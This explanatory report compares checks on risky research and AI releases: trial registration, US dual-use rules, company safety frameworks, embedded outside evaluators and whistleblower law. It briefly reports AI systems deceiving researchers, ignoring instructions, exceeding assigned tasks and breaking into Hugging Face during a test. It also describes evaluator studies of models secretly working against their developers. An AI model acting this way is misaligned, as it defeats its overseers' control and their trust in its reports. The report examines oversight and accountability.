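Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in favourable results. Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat than a placebo, but the share that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry sponsorship can't easily explain the fall, since it tends to go with favourable results and 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry support. More precise methods should have made real benefits easier to detect.

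Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so drug companies may have had fewer good ones to test. Ordinary care may also have improved, so that a new drug had less to add. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered before publication, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000.

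Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as having received their first funding before 2000, the year the database opened. Those trials were registered after the project had started, though this could still have been before anyone knew the results. So if registration did cause the change, it was probably by committing researchers to an outcome measure before they saw the data, not by acting before the work began.

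### What registration could look like in AI

The closest equivalent in AI would be to set a test for misuse before knowing how the system performs. Ruth could publish a plan for testing her tool before she finishes it. Ten people with ordinary computer skills would each spend a week trying to break into a copy of a hospital's network with the tool's help. If more than one succeeded, she would give the tool only to security teams she trusts.

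Suppose the tool is dangerous and there are five reasonable tests, each with an independent 20% chance of missing the danger. If Ruth commits to one test in advance, she has a 20% chance of a falsely reassuring result. If she runs all five and reports only the most reassuring one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. She could also move the threshold after seeing the result. If three of the ten people broke in, she might persuade herself that three was acceptable.

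Registration has limits, however. Ruth could register a test that is too easy to pass, such as one that gives people an hour instead of a week. And since AI papers seldom measure misuse, someone would first have to require a test. Registration also prevents a researcher only from changing the question later. If Ruth's tool fails the test, she can still release it, though the public plan makes that decision visible.

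### Dual-use rules in the life sciences

In biology, the US government can refuse to fund a dangerous project. In July 2026, the White House approved a policy that replaced the 2024 rules on dual-use research. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and for some research abroad, according to a summary by ASPR, a federal health agency (*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*). Gain-of-function research gives an organism or virus new properties. The policy defines the dangerous kind by seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, easier to transmit or resistant to treatment, and recreating one that has died out (Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)).

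Researchers, their institutions and the funding agency must each confirm that a project falls outside the banned categories before funding or work can proceed. An independent body with no stake in the work reviews potentially dangerous projects and can refuse them, which addresses a weakness of relying on researchers' own judgement. But the first step still depends on researchers and their institutions to recognise a possible danger.

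Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy looks at what the research could lead to. The new approach covers dangers that nobody has put on a list, but it requires predicting consequences, which is harder than checking a list. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will cause confusion (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)).

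虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, also reports that people who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them are related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, and extending it would require a new law.

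The policy is much less strict about AI. It sets up a group of officials to monitor how AI and biology are developing together, but doesn't ban using AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

No study appears to have measured whether American dual-use rules, old or new, make research safer. The new policy is only months old, and the record of the earlier rules is hard to interpret. Reason (2025), an opinion magazine, reports that the federal panel responsible for the riskiest experiments under a 2017 policy reviewed only a handful and allowed almost all of them. The panel may have reviewed so few because scientists rarely proposed anything dangerous, or because the prospect of review deterred them. Critics think funding agencies failed to send the panel experiments it should have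 seen.

Serious accidents and attacks are too rare to show whether the rules work. Investigators could instead count the projects that scientists redesigned or abandoned because of the rules, and ask independent experts, who didn't know what the scientists had decided, how dangerous each original plan was. They would also have to count useful research that the rules prevented. Losses such as the suspended tuberculosis projects are easier to see than any outbreak that the rules prevented.

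### Comparing the four checks

| Check | When it acts | Who decides | What happens on refusal | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society Review | After approval on merit, before the grant is paid | The panel advises and the funder decides | The funder can withhold the grant | Survey and interviews, with no comparison group |
| Harm-prompting software | During development | The developer | Nothing | Small randomised study of harms listed, not of conduct |
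| Trial registration | Before the results are known, at its best | Researchers choose the outcome, and anyone can check it | Journals can reject an unregistered trial | Large before-and-after change, with other possible causes |
| US dual-use rules | Before funding and before work starts | Researchers, institutions, agencies and an independent body | No federal money for the project | No study of their effect |

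None of these checks has both the power to stop a project and evidence of an effect. Officials can block a dangerous biology experiment, but no one knows whether the rules reduce danger. A developer can close Farsight, which was tested in a randomised study, and carry on with the project.

Acting early does not seem to be enough either. A developer can use Farsight on the first day of a project, but it leaves every decision to her. Trial registration often came years after a project began, but it created a public commitment that other people could check. The ESR starts early, has outsiders review the project, and makes a grant depend on the outcome. That makes it the most promising of the four for AI research, although the evidence for it is weak.

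A funder could improve that evidence with little extra work. Panels can't review every proposal in depth, so the funder could use a lottery to choose which of the less worrying ones get a full review and which get only written instructions. Two years later, assessors who didn't know which projects had been reviewed could try to misuse what each team had released. If the reviewed projects proved harder to misuse, the review would be the likely cause, and this conclusion wouldn't depend on what the researchers said about themselves.

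## Do checks on AI companies change what they release?

At least one check has changed a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a new model after poor results in its own safety tests. Outside evaluators now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, but they can't block a release, and there seems to be no public case of them stopping one. Most of these checks look for AI systems acting against their makers' wishes, and few look for ways criminals could use the systems.

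Companies now do most of the work on the most advanced AI, and they can release a model without submitting a paper to any conference. If Ruth took a job at one of them and built her flaw-finding tool into its next model, her employer would decide whether to release that model. An impact statement would matter less than the company's own tests and rules, and whether anyone could challenge its decision.

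### A cancelled release

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Gangwar reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

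The cancellation is better evidence of caution than a public statement of concern, because OpenAI gave up a product that it had expected to be much better at working without human help. But the sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the cancellation. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

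The cancellation is weaker evidence about misuse, because a company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that disobeys its customers. Suppose a disobedient model would do $100 million of damage, and the company would bear half of it through lost customers and lawsuits. Even a company that cares only about profit would then accept a delay that costs $20 million to prevent the damage. If a model would instead help fraudsters steal $100 million from strangers, and the company would bear 1% of that, the same delay would save it only $1 million. A company could therefore cancel the disobedient model and release the one that helps fraudsters while its attitude to harm stayed the same.

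Restricted releases bear more directly on misuse. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected firms, and OpenAI initially offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, much as it had held back GPT-2 in 2019. These decisions changed who could use the models, but they don't show that concern about misuse was the only reason, because selling a scarce product to chosen customers can also be good business.

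An accident can also slow a company down. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. TechSpot reported that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also suspended research in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet, and restarted some of it under tighter controls. These steps affected training as well as release, which conference rules can't do. But OpenAI took them only after its existing precautions had failed.

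### What a cancelled release can show

Nobody outside OpenAI can say what it would have released without its safety tests, because there is no otherwise identical company without tests to compare it with. Companies also choose what to disclose. OpenAI confirmed a report in *The Wall Street Journal* that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company could drop a model without announcing it, or release one despite a worrying result and never publish the result.

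Even a complete list of cancelled models would be hard to interpret. Suppose three companies each develop 20 models and cancel any that fail testing. Company A trains carefully, tests strictly, and cancels one. Company B trains carelessly but uses the same tests, and cancels five. Company C is equally careless and doesn't test, so it cancels none. Counting cancellations would make B look the most cautious and A only slightly more cautious than C.

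To judge the tests, outsiders would need to know how dangerous each model was and what standard it had to meet. Companies have begun to publish such standards, but usually in vague terms.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks from its models. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If Ruth's colleagues recommended a delay, the people who could overrule them would also be responsible for the company's commercial success.

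Companies can change their frameworks too. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. A race can in this way weaken precautions at a company that would prefer to keep them. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, including disinformation, from the risks it tests for before release and left it to usage policies and monitoring. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development.

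A company can revise its safety rules without weakening them. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company that never revised its rules would be applying old tests to much more capable models. But outsiders often can't tell whether a revision updates the rules or weakens them, because companies don't always explain their changes.

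*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The table compares the median company with a hypothetical one that copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
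|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The right-hand column matters most, because it doesn't assume that a young industry should match aviation. A company could score three times the median by adopting only what its competitors had already promised. The gap is widest in governance, where companies need no new science to improve. For instance, seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

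The scores measure written commitments, not conduct. A company that tests its models thoroughly but writes little about it would score badly, and one with an impressive document might ignore it. Anthropic received the top score in 2025 and dropped its pause pledge a few months later.

Vague wording makes it even harder to connect the documents to decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a limit, nobody can show that a company discounted a harm, because the company never committed to how much weight it would give that harm.

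Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. Suppose each company may release a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one available. After ten releases at that limit, the accepted risk would be 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though no company had exceeded its riskiest rival by more than 5%.

Companies' attention to misuse is patchy. The frameworks mostly cover dangers that companies have already listed, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company, like a single researcher, can overlook a harm because nobody is responsible for looking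 for it.

Law has started to give the frameworks some force. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and a company that breaks its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The maximum fine for one violation equals about five minutes of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue, which was about $100 billion on an annualised basis by July 2026. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, or to promise only to "consider" a pause, since it is hard to prove that a company failed to consider one.

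### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. An AI system can do damage inside the company long before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Many risks also depend on the company's controls, which an evaluator can't examine by testing the model alone.

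In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like that of an employee. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets outsiders examine the safety evidence and report their conclusions because publishing all of it would help criminals or competitors. The update also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

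Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove sensitive information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table shows the terms for two of them, taken from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) and Mowshowitz's discussion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

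| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models secretly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? |
| Time | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redactions | OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for the removal of non-public information |
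| Other limits | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What readers will learn about the limits | How redactions and refusals affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work.

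Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

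None of OpenAI's four assessors focuses mainly on misuse. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, but METR's published work at Anthropic concerns how AI systems behave and the speed of AI research. An evaluator could have excellent access to a model and still never test how a fraudster could use it.

### What companies and outsiders report

Embedded evaluators can compare what a company believes with what it tells the public, which is the most direct test for withholding. METR has already found a small difference. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than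 too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's public sentence agreed with its best estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2 or how unsure the company was. This is a mild case of withholding that nobody could have found by reading the public report.

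The two also differed in their conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

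That reason may be sound, since publishing the details might speed up the race that worries Anthropic. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, as they once had to trust Anthropic's. This is still an improvement, because METR has no product to sell and can disclose that redactions took place. An earlier review had weaker safeguards. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, note that Anthropic could have vetoed all of it, although Anthropic redacted nothing and they changed none of their conclusions.

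For more ordinary harms, the main comparison is *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), in which Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations by outsiders. The developers' reporting was sparse and had declined over time on bias and environmental effects. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but usually after release, when their findings could influence only the next version. They also lacked access to information such as the source of the training data.

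### Independence and authority

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two are too close socially. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

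METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for this work, which removes an obvious incentive to favour them. But in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even when it cost them money, so refusing payment may not be enough. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence of independence, though limited, because it didn't threaten a release.

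The objection that embedded evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners have government authority. METR can publish a criticism and hope that customers, employees or officials respond. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

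Criticism can change an AI company's conduct even when the critics have no formal power over it. After an outside review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, the company widened the monitoring's coverage, but this did not change what it released.

To show whether evaluators influence releases, a company could write down its provisional decision to release, restrict or delay a model before reading an evaluator's report on it. The company would make a final decision after reading the report, and the evaluator would later publish both decisions. If all of 20 provisional decisions to release stood, the reports probably changed nothing, but if four became delays, the reports probably mattered. Staff might be stricter at the first stage knowing that a report was coming, so the record would miss some of the evaluators' influence. It would also need to separate misuse from other risks.

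### Staff who speak out

Employees often know about a problem before evaluators do, but OpenAI's terms make it harder for employees to tell them. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but an employee who fears the company's reaction is unlikely to want it notified.

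In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements silenced the people best placed to warn about AI risks. Ordinary whistleblower law didn't help, they said, because it protects reports of illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up anonymous channels to the board and to regulators, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

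Their fear of retaliation had some basis. The month before, journalists had revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. Such an agreement gives employees a direct financial reason to stay silent, whatever they believe about the risk.

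SB-53, which took effect in January 2026, adopts part of what the signatories wanted. It protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or inside the company, but doesn't give the same protection to those who go to a journalist. The law defines catastrophic as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

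No study appears to have tested whether such protection changes what companies release. A successful internal warning may never become public, and people who speak out publicly have often already left the company, as Jacob Coxon had. The law would also do little for someone like the junior researcher who kept quiet about the misuse of a face-swapping program, because that danger did not meet the law's definition of catastrophic.
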